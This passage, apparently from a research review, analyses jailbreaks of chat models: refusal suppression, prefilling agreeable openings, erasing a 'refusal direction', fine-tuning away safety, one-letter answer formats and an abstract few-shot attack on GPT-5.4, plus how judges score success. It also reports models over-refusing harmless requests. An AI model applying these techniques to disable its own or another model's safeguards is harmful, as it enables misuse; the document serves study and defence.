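Developers could instead increase the reward for refusing or reduce β. Reducing β gives the model more freedom to exploit errors in the reward, and too strong a reward for refusing could make the model refuse harmless requests. Claude v1.3 may illustrate both the benefit and the drawback of training a model to refuse. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. A popular role-play prompt succeeded on 75% of requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude, but with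 that prompt Claude also failed to answer the harmless question about the unicorn. Each of the 32 harmful requests still succeeded on Claude with at least one of the other prompts.

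## What changes inside the model when refusal is suppressed

Wei and colleagues could see GPT-4's and Claude's responses to each prompt, but not the computation that produced them. Researchers with white-box access can inspect a model's internal computation and change it to see the effects. Much of this work concerns other jailbreaks, so it often provides only indirect evidence about refusal suppression. It does examine whether a model that complies has stopped detecting the harm in a request or has only stopped refusing, which can't be determined from success rates.

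### Why the first few tokens matter so much

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so training can make a harmful answer rare by lowering only the probability of its first token. Suppose a model trained never to reveal how a novel ends opens with an agreeable word 0.1% of the time. After such a word, it reveals the ending 90% of the time, just as it did before training. The model therefore opens agreeably and reveals the ending in only 0.09% of replies, but if something else supplies the agreeable word, it reveals the ending in 90% of them.

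Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that real safety training works much like this. On 330 harmful requests, the chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its responses with one of two stock phrases, and Gemma 7B began 96.7% with a single phrase. The researchers also tested the base versions of both models, which had no safety training, by starting each answer with the first words of a refusal. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama 2, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. Pretraining had already taught these models how to finish a refusal, so safety training could make them refuse largely by teaching them to start one.

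The researchers then measured where in an answer safety training had changed the models. They gave the base and chat versions the same harmful answer and compared their predictions at each token:

difference at token k = KL(P_chat(· | x, y₁ … y_k₋₁) ‖ P_base(· | x, y₁ … y_k₋₁))

Here x is the request and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the harmful answer. The difference between the chat and base versions was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat version continued it much as the base version would have. As Qi and colleagues supplied more of the harmful answer themselves, the share of requests on which the attack succeeded rose from near zero to over 50%. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples also changed the opening tokens most, and six small updates raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

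They trace the pattern to training. People who write example refusals don't begin by answering the question. Later, when developers score the model's own answers, nearly all its answers to harmful requests already open with a refusal, so training rarely penalises a harmful answer that is already under way. Later papers also point to the size of the training updates. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early tokens receive stronger updates because they influence every token after them. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that updates at later tokens stay small because a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. Other training methods can reach later tokens, as *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports, or move the main change to an explicit assessment before the answer,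 as in *ShallowDefend* (2026).

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) tested how long a model can still be brought back to refusing after it starts to comply. He forced Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, to begin with an agreeable phrase, which cut its refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. He then strengthened the model's internal signal for harm at different points in a window made up of that phrase and the next 18 tokens. Strengthening it over the first half of the window raised refusals to 42%, about the same as strengthening it over the whole window. Strengthening it over the second half raised them to only 6%, even at double strength, and strengthening it only at the very start raised them to 9%. This suggests that compliance could still be reversed during the first several tokens, but rarely after that.

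Kwon also blocked attention from the early part of the answer to the agreeable phrase. In a base model with no safety training, this cut the share of harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. The phrase's effect appears to come from ordinary text continuation, as in the second step of Wei and colleagues' account, and not to depend on a special weakness in safety training.

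### The refusal direction

For every token, each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers called an activation. One can treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space may correspond to some property of the text. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that goes with refusing in 13 open chat models of 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and subtracted one average from the other:

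r = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (6, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Then r = (5, 0), so only the first number separates the two groups. A new request with activation (5, 9) would have a larger component along r than one with activation (1, 9). The researchers computed r at many layers and token positions and kept the version that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests.

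Adding the refusal direction to the models' activations made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Erasing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, while most scores on general tests barely changed. The exception was TruthfulQA, where the largest model in each family lost between 1.0 and 3.5 percentage points.

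Erasing the "single direction" associated with refusal suppresses refusals more in some models than in others. After the erasure, Qwen 7B answered 79.2% of a set of HarmBench requests with its default system prompt and 74.8% without that prompt. Llama 2 70B answered 62.9% without its system prompt but only 4.4% with it, so something in that model could still produce refusals. Arditi and colleagues also acknowledge that the direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal, because they found it by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones.

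The prompt alone can weaken the refusal signal. On Qwen 1.8B, a string found by GCG search lowered activation along the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request, but random strings of the same length did not. The eight attention heads that contributed most to this activation shifted their attention from the request to the string. This result comes from one string on one small model, but it shows how text placed next to a request can interfere with refusal.

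In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched directly for directions that control refusal, instead of taking averages. In every model they tested, they found up to five such directions at right angles to one another, and mixtures of these (with no negative weights) also controlled refusal. The right angles did not make the directions independent, since erasing one also weakened another in later layers. When the researchers required that erasing one direction leave the others undisturbed, they still found several that controlled refusal. Refusal therefore seems to depend on more than one mechanism, and a low reading on Arditi's direction doesn't prove that the model has lost every tendency to refuse.

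*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, of incomplete questions and of tasks the model can't perform. The directions differed considerably, but strengthening any of them made the models refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Which direction was strengthened mostly affected how the models refused, for instance by citing a policy or by asking for missing information. Erasing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

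### Recognising harm and refusing

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that the refusal direction is distinct from the model's representation of harm, with evidence from Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. If so, weakening the refusal direction would not necessarily stop the model from registering a request as harmful. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole input, which comes after the formatting that closes the user's turn.

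At the end of the request, the models' internal representations mostly grouped requests by whether they were harmful, even when a model went on to answer a harmful request or wrongly refuse a harmless one. By the end of the whole input, requests were grouped by whether the model answered or refused them. The models thus seem to encode whether a request is harmful slightly before they encode whether to refuse it.

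Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. To test them separately, they followed each request with a question asking whether it could cause harm, which the model should answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request about killing the lights in a room, the right answer is "No", which is also a typical refusal word, so strengthening the two directions should have opposite effects. Strengthening the harmfulness direction flipped such answers to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, weakening the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but weakening the refusal direction did not. A model can therefore lose much of its refusal signal and still classify a request as harmful when asked.

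Jailbreaks differ in which signal they affect. In the same study, optimised strings and jailbreak templates generally lowered the refusal signal, and in some cases the harmfulness signal stayed high. Persuasive prompts sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal too, so the model represented the request as harmless. *HARC* (2026) reports that a role-play jailbreak suppressed only the refusal signal, while an attack called CodeAttack suppressed both. With the role-play prompt, both signals came back strongly during the answer, but too late to change it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) likewise found that signs of harm became easier to detect inside the model as a harmful answer got longer.

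Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested 25 kinds of jailbreak, including refusal suppression. Refusal suppression succeeded on 84% of 352 harmful requests with Vicuna 13B, 72% with Vicuna 7B, 47% with Qwen1.5 14B and 32% with MPT 7B. The researchers computed a harmfulness direction from pairs of harmful and harmless questions and found that successful jailbreaks reduced activation along it in most of the models. The size of the reduction didn't predict success. One role-play prompt reduced the activation relatively little in Qwen and still succeeded on 97% of requests.

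When refusal is suppressed, the model most likely still represents much of the harm in a request, although none of these studies ran Zhao's question test on refusal suppression. Ball and colleagues did measure a drop in "harmfulness", but they took their main measurements at the tag that closes the user's turn, where Zhao and colleagues later found mostly refusal. Their measure may therefore largely reflect the refusal signal. When they computed the direction from all the tokens of the request instead, the drops were smaller in three of the four models, which fits this interpretation.

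The same study found that different jailbreaks have some internal effects in common. The researchers averaged the changes in activations that refusal suppression caused, then subtracted that average while the models processed many kinds of jailbreaks, all of which had previously worked. Only 0% to 5% of them still succeeded, depending on the model, compared with 57% to 71% when the researchers subtracted a random change of the same size. For most of the models, these jailbreaks included Wei and colleagues' few-shot prompt. Refusal suppression and few-shot attacks may therefore share part of their mechanism, although subtracting any change that makes a model more likely to comply could produce the same result.

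Harm recognition and refusal are separable but connected. In Kwon's experiments, an agreeable opening can't alter the model's harm signal for a request, because the model computes that signal before the opening appears. At full strength, the opening made almost every request succeed, so the harm signal hardly mattered. A weaker opening left 41 requests refused and 29 answered, and the refused requests tended to have stronger harm signals. Depending on the layer, a randomly chosen refused request scored higher than a randomly chosen answered one 63% to 72% of the time. These results suggest that the harm signal still makes refusal more likely during an attack, but the prompt can outweigh it.

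### Forcing a one-letter answer

Multiple-choice tests usually tell the model to reply with only a letter. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) found that this instruction can suppress refusals even though it doesn't mention refusal. They tested two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

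Llama first responded to each question ten times, and Qwen eight times, without seeing the answer options. A search for refusal phrases marked about 10% of Llama's responses and 1.3% of Qwen's as refusals. When the questions were multiple-choice, the most probable next token was almost always one of the four answer letters, even for questions that Llama had refused at least six times out of ten. The models also got refused questions right about as often as the others. They therefore had the knowledge to answer the questions they refused, and a high score on a multiple-choice test does little to predict whether a model would refuse in conversation.

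To find the cause, the researchers took 154 questions that Llama had mostly refused when asked openly but answered correctly as multiple choice. They compared the question and options alone with versions that added a role sentence, or both a role sentence and a format instruction requiring a single-letter answer. The role sentence only described the task as a multiple-choice question with one right option.

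Adding the format instruction cut a proxy for refusal from about 0.5 to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. The role sentence alone left the proxy at about 0.34 to 0.52, so the options themselves weren't what suppressed the refusals. The result was the same across three wordings, and moving the text between the system prompt and the user's message made no detectable difference.

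The proxy for refusal was the probability that the reply would begin with "I". This works well on open questions, where 99.5% of Llama's refusals began that way and only 1.7% of its other responses did. It is less informative when the model is told to write A, B, C or D. A model that follows that instruction can't begin with "I", so the proxy falls whatever happens to the signals behind refusal. The proxy would also count a reply that began "I think the answer is", even though that isn't a refusal.

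#### Inside the two models

The internal measurements provide some evidence beyond the proxy. Epifantsev and colleagues used a tuned lens, a tool that estimates the model's next-token prediction from each layer's activations. In Llama, when the questions were multiple choice, the correct letter's probability rose steeply between layers 15 and 18, and the refusal proxy stayed near zero throughout. When the questions were open, the proxy rose gradually from about layer 11. Qwen showed the same contrast at later layers.

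They also measured how closely Llama's activations lined up with a refusal direction, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Questions that Llama mostly refused scored 0.11 to 0.12 in open-ended form and 0.035 to 0.038 as multiple choice. Harmless control prompts scored about 0.03. The multiple-choice format cut the score to about a third, but even the open-ended score was low compared with about 0.34 for a reference set of harmful prompts. The researchers computed the direction from a different set of prompts, so it may fit these technical questions poorly. The drop concerns refusal, so it doesn't show whether Llama's activations still encoded the harm.

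To test whether choosing a letter causes the model to hold back refusal, the researchers switched off (ablated) the ten attention heads that contributed most to the probabilities of the four letters. If it does, refusal should return when those heads are off. In Llama, the correct letter's probability fell from about 0.77 to 0.64 or 0.65, and the refusal proxy rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers changed little. The proxy rose more than it would have if the lost probability had spread over all other tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities, which would have brought it to only about 0.012.

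Still, the proxy recovered to only about a tenth of the level it had without the format instruction, and Llama usually chose the correct letter anyway. Refusal also did not return when the system prompt demanded a letter, the condition the experiment most needed to explain. The heads may also do more than choose letters. If they help the model follow format instructions in general, switching them off could simply return it to its usual way of opening a reply. Kwon showed how easily such a test can mislead. Replacing an early activation in an attacked model with one from harmful requests restored refusal in every case, but so did replacing it with one from harmless requests, because the replacement merely disrupted the attack.

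The results on Qwen3-8B were weaker. The format instruction made Qwen commit to a letter, as it had with Llama, but switching off heads barely affected the letter and didn't restore refusal. Qwen's activations had almost no similarity to the refusal direction in either format. Qwen had refused few of the questions, so these comparisons used only 40 that it answered correctly as multiple choice and 27 that it got wrong. The causal evidence therefore comes from a single model with 8 billion parameters, and much larger models may work differently.

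#### A cousin of refusal suppression

Refusal suppression forbids the words used to refuse, and a format instruction can require an answer too short to contain a refusal. Both create competing objectives, because following a harmless-looking rule about form conflicts with refusing. An instruction to answer with a single letter is an extreme case, since the first token is the whole answer and the model cannot refuse later in the response.

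It is also easier for the attacker than most jailbreaks. A single letter reveals much less than written instructions would, and Epifantsev and colleagues measured the probability of the first token rather than the harm in a full response.

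## Why the format of the examples matters

If safety training never taught a model to refuse requests in a certain format, switching to that format can weaken refusal even when nothing in the prompt conflicts with refusing. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalisation, their second explanation for jailbreaks. It may explain why a 2026 OpenAI model resisted harmful examples written as questions and answers but often complied when the same examples looked like an abstract exercise.

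### Abilities that safety training didn't cover

Suppose a developer uses only English questions to train a model never to reveal how a novel ends. A user who forbids the usual words of a refusal creates competing objectives, because the model can't obey the user and also refuse in its usual way. Asking the question in Welsh can work without that conflict, because the model learned enough Welsh in pretraining to understand the question but may have learned to refuse only in English.

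Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model is likely to have abilities that safety training missed. One is reading the encoding used in Wei and colleagues' combined attacks, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. The encoding alone succeeded on 34% of requests with GPT-4 but only 3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave unclear responses to 91%, so the more capable model was easier to attack this way. Wei and colleagues conclude that bigger models won't solve the problem and may make it worse unless safety training broadens too.

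The same experiment shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. The prompt that succeeded on 34% of requests also asked for an encoded answer. Against GPT-4, encoding only the request succeeded 9% of the time, and asking only for an encoded answer succeeded 6% of the time. If the attack worked only because safety training had missed encoded requests, encoding the request alone should have worked about as well as doing both. Asking for an encoded answer may help because the model's stock refusals no longer fit the required form, which is closer to the competing-objectives explanation.

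### What would count against the explanation?

Outsiders usually can't see a company's safety training data, so they could explain any successful attack by saying that training must have missed that kind of prompt. No result would count against that explanation. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly.

If these attacks succeed because safety training covered their format poorly, a model should refuse a request less often in an unfamiliar format than in a familiar one, and training it to refuse in the new format should close the gap. The attacks would need another explanation if models failed just as often in formats that safety training had covered thoroughly, or if training in a few formats reliably produced refusals in all the others.

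Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, tested the effect of format by presenting the same requests as text or as pictures of text, in one message or several, and in English, Welsh or Tamil. GPT-4o gave at least partly harmful answers to 10% of requests in English text, 24% of those in Welsh text and 37% of those in English text split across several images.

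However, unfamiliarity alone did not reliably predict which formats would work. No text request in Welsh or Tamil succeeded on the two Gemini models, but Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 72% of requests shown as a single image. Splitting a request over several messages helped attackers on some models and hindered them on others. Safety training can also make models refuse harmless requests. Claude Sonnet refused 69% of those presented in unusual image formats, possibly because it had seen such formats more often in safety training than in pretraining.

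Broomfield and colleagues also had GPT-4o restate each disguised request in plain English, and blocked the original if the model refused the restatement. The success rate of their strongest image attacks fell from 44% to 6%. This is good evidence of mismatched generalisation, because the model refused most of these requests once they were in a familiar form.

Two studies of agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) suggest that safety training generalises across some changes and not others, though neither study concerns refusals. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), training agents not to exceed their permissions for profit also reduced violations when the names, documents and tools changed, and even when a limit on the total became a separate limit for each account. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) reports that models learned to imitate safe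 and unsafe examples about equally well on the training tasks, but that the safe behaviour was considerably harder to carry over to new tasks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) accordingly recommends that testers report how consistently a model behaves across different versions of the same request.

### The same examples as an abstract task

Polyakov and Kuznetsov designed a few-shot attack that presents its examples as a rule-learning exercise. The prompt contains harmless and harmful examples of an abstract rule, and the model has to answer the real request with an output that fits the rule. For example, an attacker trying to learn how a novel ends might set a logic puzzle in which some of the entries are endings. The real request is in ordinary words, so the model has nothing to decode, and the whole prompt fits in one user message.

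The main comparison used GPT-5.4, with three harmful and three harmless examples. The researchers picked five harmful requests before the experiments and tried each one ten times in each format. The examples never worked when they were written as plain questions and answers. They succeeded in 58% of attempts when recast as an abstract task, and in 22% when recast in a less abstract version. The request on its own always failed.

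The plain format, which had worked well on Vicuna in 2023, failed on this newer model in all 50 attempts. Its true success rate on these requests could still be as high as about 7%. The result also doesn't extend to every recent model, since Dai and Patel found several open ones that don't resist plain examples.

The abstract format did not work without harmful examples either. With three harmless examples in the prompt, success varied with the number of harmful ones as follows:

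| Harmful examples | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 28% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 3 | 54% |
| 4 | 70% |
| 5 | 94% |

The small dip at three is probably noise. Six of the paper's experiments included the same starting condition, and its success rate stayed between 52% and 58%, so the results are fairly repeatable for these five requests.

Harmless examples strengthened the attack too. With three harmful examples and no harmless ones, 14% of attempts succeeded. Adding harmless examples raised the success rate to as much as 94%, though the increase was not steady. Dai and Patel found the opposite in Llama and Gemma, where harmless examples in an ordinary conversation made the models less likely to comply. In the abstract task, harmless examples help define the rule by contrast, so their effect may depend on how the model interprets the task.

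### Three success rates for GPT-5.4

Polyakov and Kuznetsov report three very different success rates for the abstract attack on GPT-5.4.

| Test | Requests | Attempts | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best result while developing the attack | 5 | 50 | 100% |
| HarmBench subset | 20 | 200 | 24% |
| Survey of ten models | 5 | 172 | 1.7% |

The 100% is the best result from 31 conditions that the researchers tried on the same five requests. They then combined the settings that had done well and tested the combination on 20 requests from HarmBench. The 24% from that test is a better estimate of how well the attack works on new requests. Some drop is normal when researchers tune a method on a few cases and test it on others.

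The HarmBench requests also varied in difficulty. Eight failed in all ten attempts, while one succeeded every time. Harassment requests succeeded in 75% of attempts, compared with 3% for drugs and 2% for violence. Polyakov and Kuznetsov suggest that safety training concentrates on physical harm, which is plausible, but they could not check it. The request that always succeeded closely resembled one of the examples in the prompt. Excluding that request, the overall success rate would be 20%.

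The paper's 95% confidence interval for the HarmBench result, 18.6% to 30.4%, is too narrow because it treats all 200 attempts as independent. Ten attempts at one request provide much less information about other requests than one attempt at each of ten requests. Treating each request's success rate as one observation gives an interval of roughly 9% to 39%. The format comparison has a similar weakness. Its 29 successes must have come from at least three of the five requests, but the paper's very small p-value doesn't show that the difference would hold for other kinds of requests.

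The 1.7% is harder to explain because the paper says the survey used the strongest configuration, apparently the one that achieved 24% on HarmBench. However, a later passage refers to successes across "all attack variants", and including weaker variants would have lowered the average. The survey may also have used different requests. The paper doesn't resolve the discrepancy, so neither the 1.7% nor the 100% is a reliable estimate of GPT-5.4's general vulnerability.

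Both researchers work for Adversa AI, which sells security testing for AI systems. The company's announcement of the study, *We broke GPT-5.4 safety with 10 examples and 2 words*, gives a headline figure of 60% for GPT-5.4. This is the share of the survey's five requests that succeeded at least once, not the share of attempts. The success rate across 172 attempts was 1.7%, or three successes, so the 60% appears to rest on one answer to each of three requests.

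### Differences between models

Six of the ten OpenAI models in the survey never complied in 170 to 175 attempts each. A month later, Adversa AI published a larger study, *100 AI Models against IICL attack* (2026), which tested ten versions of the attack on models from 17 developers. It again used only five requests, trying each one five times per version. The table compares the share of successful attempts in the two studies. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, the May figures are averages of the published rates for the ten versions.

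| Model | April survey | May study |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.9% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 14.3% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.2% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 66% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Pro | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro | 0% | not reported |

The models that resisted in April also resisted in May, wherever the May study reports a result. Of the other four, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 were less vulnerable than GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o in April but more vulnerable in May. Polyakov and Kuznetsov read the April results as a sign that newer models were improving, whereas the May study calls GPT-5.4 a "dramatic safety regression". In May, the company sent prompts for GPT-5.4 directly to OpenAI but reached most other models through an intermediary. Any filtering by the intermediary would have made those models look safer relative to GPT-5.4.

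GPT-4.1 mini alone judged all the answers in April, with no human check. Adversa AI later rescored most of the May answers with a separate classifier, which agreed with the original scores on 97.9% of them. The large differences are therefore unlikely to come from errors specific to one judge, although both judges could share the same errors.

Some of the resistant models may have done better because they reason before answering, writing out intermediate steps first. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.4 doesn't do this by default, and developers can set its temperature only when reasoning is off. Polyakov and Kuznetsov varied the temperature, which made no clear difference, so at least those tests must have run without reasoning. The May study gives a useful comparison because it varied reasoning within the same model. GPT-5 never complied with reasoning on, but complied in 32.5%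 of attempts when the researchers cut its reasoning to a minimum.

Reasoning might help a model work out what the exercise really asks for, much as restating disguised requests in plain English helped GPT-4o. But reasoning can't fully explain resistance, because GPT-5.2 also answers without reasoning by default and still resisted the attack, while DeepSeek R1, which does reason, complied in 71% of attempts. Resistance must also depend on how developers train their models, or on filters around them.

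The May study also included attacks with plain examples. The In-Context Attack succeeded in 1.1% of attempts and many-shot jailbreaking in 1.6%, compared with 24.3% for the abstract attack. Adversa AI says it ran these comparisons on all 100 combinations of model and reasoning setting, but it reports only enough attempts to cover about 42. The figures support the earlier finding that format matters, but they are weak evidence for how the attacks rank across all current models.

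### Hidden intent, a different task or another instruction

Polyakov and Kuznetsov argue that safety training teaches a model to refuse certain topics and phrasings, while in-context learning depends on the structure of the examples. On this account, the abstract format doesn't resemble the requests the model learned to refuse, so the pattern in the examples determines the answer. This is a form of mismatched generalisation. Their explanation would also fit the many-shot results in which changing the dialogue labels made an attack easier.

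The format does little to hide the harmful intent. The request is in plain words, and one version of the prompt openly marked the wanted answers as harmful. That version succeeded in 52% of attempts, the same rate as a version with neutral symbols. The model may still represent the request as harmful without refusing it, as Zhao and colleagues found with other jailbreaks. The tests on GPT-5.4 were black-box, so they can't show whether the signal for harm weakened or only the signal for refusal.

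A change in the apparent task fits the results better. A model that treats the prompt as an exercise may focus on finding an output that fits the rule rather than on deciding whether to help a user. This would explain why harmless examples strengthened the attack, since they make the rule clearer. It would also explain why examples from a different category of harm still worked in 70% of attempts. Examples from the same category worked in 86%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

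The abstract prompt also adds a competing instruction, because it requires an output that satisfies a condition and a refusal wouldn't satisfy it. Plain questions and answers only suggest what should come next. The prompts printed in the paper also contain explicit directions about how to treat the inputs and how detailed to be. The paper doesn't print the plain version, so readers can't check whether it included equivalent directions. Part of the jump from 0% to 58% could therefore come from instructions rather than the format. In the May study, Adversa AI cites competing objectives as a way to understand such attacks, although the April paper had emphasised prompts unlike those in safety training.

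The attack does not succeed without harmful examples, which counts against the simplest version of this rival explanation, that the added instructions alone make it work. But the model also learns from the examples what the instructions mean. Without harmful examples, the prompt never establishes that the instructions call for a harmful output, so the model has less of a conflict to resolve.

A better experiment would vary the format and the instruction separately. Researchers could add the same demand to plain examples and write an abstract task in which a refusal would satisfy the rule. If plain examples with the demand worked as well as the abstract version, competing objectives would be the better explanation. If the abstract version still worked when refusing was a valid answer, the format itself would matter more.

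Retraining could test mismatched generalisation more directly. Polyakov and Kuznetsov suggest adding abstract tasks to safety training as a defence, but didn't try it. Someone with an open model could teach it to refuse some harmful requests in this format, then test it on new topics in the same format and on familiar topics in other unusual formats. Refusals that carried over only to new topics would suggest that developers have to cover each format separately. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* predicts that attackers could also combine techniques a model resists individually into a prompt unlike anything in its safety training.

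## What counts as a successful attack

To decide whether a few-shot or refusal-suppression attack succeeded, researchers have read the responses themselves, searched them for refusal phrases, or used other models to judge them. The same responses can yield a very high success rate when judged one way and a rate near zero when judged another. The number of tries allowed per request can change the success rate just as much.

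### Four kinds of judge

The simplest method is to use a program that searches each response for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". It counts every response without one as a success, whether or not the response answers the request.

Human labels are the usual standard for checking other judges. To build the StrongREJECT benchmark, Souly and colleagues hired five people to rate responses from 1 to 5 as an attacker hoping to use the information would. They told the raters to check facts online and ignore disclaimers that didn't affect the content. Human labelling is slow and expensive, and the $2,500 budget paid for only 1,361 labelled responses. People without specialist knowledge may also be unable to tell whether a technical answer is correct.

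A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to sort new responses. It is fast, but its results depend on what the labels measured. For instance, a classifier trained on which of two answers people preferred may not detect harm in an unusual format.

The last method is to give a general-purpose model written instructions for scoring how useful a response is. StrongREJECT uses this formula:

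score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge rates the response from 1 to 5 for specificity and for convincingness, and the program rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1. A willing response rated 5 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing response rated 1 on both.

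### Why phrase searches fail for refusal suppression

Refusal-suppression prompts forbid the same phrases that a keyword-matching judge uses to detect refusals. Suppose a developer has trained a model never to reveal how a novel ends, and a user asks for the ending while forbidding "sorry", "can't" and "unfortunately". The judge counts any response without those words as a success, even if it doesn't reveal the ending.

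| Response | Reveals the ending? | Verdict of the phrase search |
|---|---|---|
| "The last chapter is best read for yourself." | No | Success |
| "Events build to a conclusion that settles the main questions." | No | Success |
| "The gardener inherits the house and burns it down." | Yes | Success |
| "Sorry for the spoiler, but the gardener inherits the house." | Yes | Failure |

The search gives a 75% success rate when the true rate is 50%, and it misclassifies three of the four responses. It would give a 100% success rate for a model that obeyed the wording rules but never revealed an ending. A search for "As an AI language model" would also have missed GPT-4's refusal that began "Being an AI language model".

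Comparing the attack with plain requests doesn't correct the error. The search detects the stock phrases the model uses to refuse plain requests, but it misses many refusals once the attack bans those phrases. The attack therefore appears to work even if it changes only the wording of the refusals.

The error in the table's last row occurs in practice. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, read a sample of responses that five judge models had all marked as harmful. About a fifth opened with a refusal or a defensive or educational remark, but most of these then gave the requested content. A phrase search or a person who read only the opening could record such a response as a refusal.

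### How earlier claims shrank

Souly and colleagues compared automatic judges' scores with their human labels, which were converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows five of the judges. Bias is how far a judge's scores were above or below the human scores on average, and error is the average size of the difference, ignoring direction. Rank correlation measures how closely a judge's ranking of 17 attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the ranking from the human labels, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

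| Judge | Bias | Error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 rating harmfulness | +0.208 | 0.262 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.161 | 0.197 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench's classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT's scoring instructions | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |

The phrase search overstated success by almost half the scale. It also tended to rank the less useful attacks higher, so subtracting a constant would not correct its results. HarmBench's classifier did nearly as well as StrongREJECT. Both judges had lower errors because many responses were plainly harmless. On responses that people had rated at least partly harmful, the error rose to 0.239 for HarmBench's classifier and 0.196 for StrongREJECT. StrongREJECT also had an advantage, since its creators wrote the instructions for the human labellers and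 asked them to judge usefulness too.

Souly and colleagues checked one study's claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic had a 43% success rate on GPT-4. The study's published example showed only the first part of a response to a request for dangerous instructions. When Souly and colleagues generated three complete responses to the same request, all began much like the published one, but none contained useful information.

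In Souly and colleagues' larger test, only two attacks averaged above 0.5 on GPT-4o. The most effective attacks used a second model to rewrite the request or argue for it. The test included refusal suppression, the few-shot prompt from the 2023 study and the three combinations, but the researchers don't name any of these among the highly effective attacks.

These scores are lower than the published rates, but the two aren't directly comparable, because StrongREJECT averages usefulness and most earlier papers counted successes. An average of 0.25 could mean one perfect answer and three refusals, or four vague answers rated 2 out of 5 on both scales. An attacker would find the first result much more useful.

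### Judges still disagree

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using 50 AdvBench requests. It judged whether the attacks succeeded using a phrase search, a classifier trained on human preferences, and Qwen3-30B following StrongREJECT's instructions. The table gives the percentage of requests counted as successful, averaged over the three models.

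| Attack | Phrase search | Classifier | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| Nested fictional scenes | 66.0 | 0 | 37.3 |
| Persuasion | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| Few-shot attack with 20 examples | 14.0 | 1.3 | 15.3 |
| No attack | 12.7 | 1.3 | 8.0 |

Of the eight attacks, translation ranked first under the phrase search and the classifier but last under the usefulness score. The researchers read the responses that the classifier's selection method had picked for Vicuna and found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English. But the classifier wasn't consistently more lenient than the usefulness score, since it found no successes for the fictional scenes.

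For the few-shot attack, the phrase search and the usefulness score gave roughly similar results, as expected, since examples of compliance don't include an instruction to avoid the model's usual refusal phrases. The attack did little better than a plain request, and almost all its successes were on Vicuna. Wei, Wang and colleagues, by contrast, reported an 89% success rate on AdvBench for Vicuna with 15 examples. The newer study ran Llama 2 and Vicuna with a context of only 2,048 tokens, which 20 questions and answers may well have exceeded, so its low rate is weak evidence that the earlier one was inflated. The study did not test refusal suppression.

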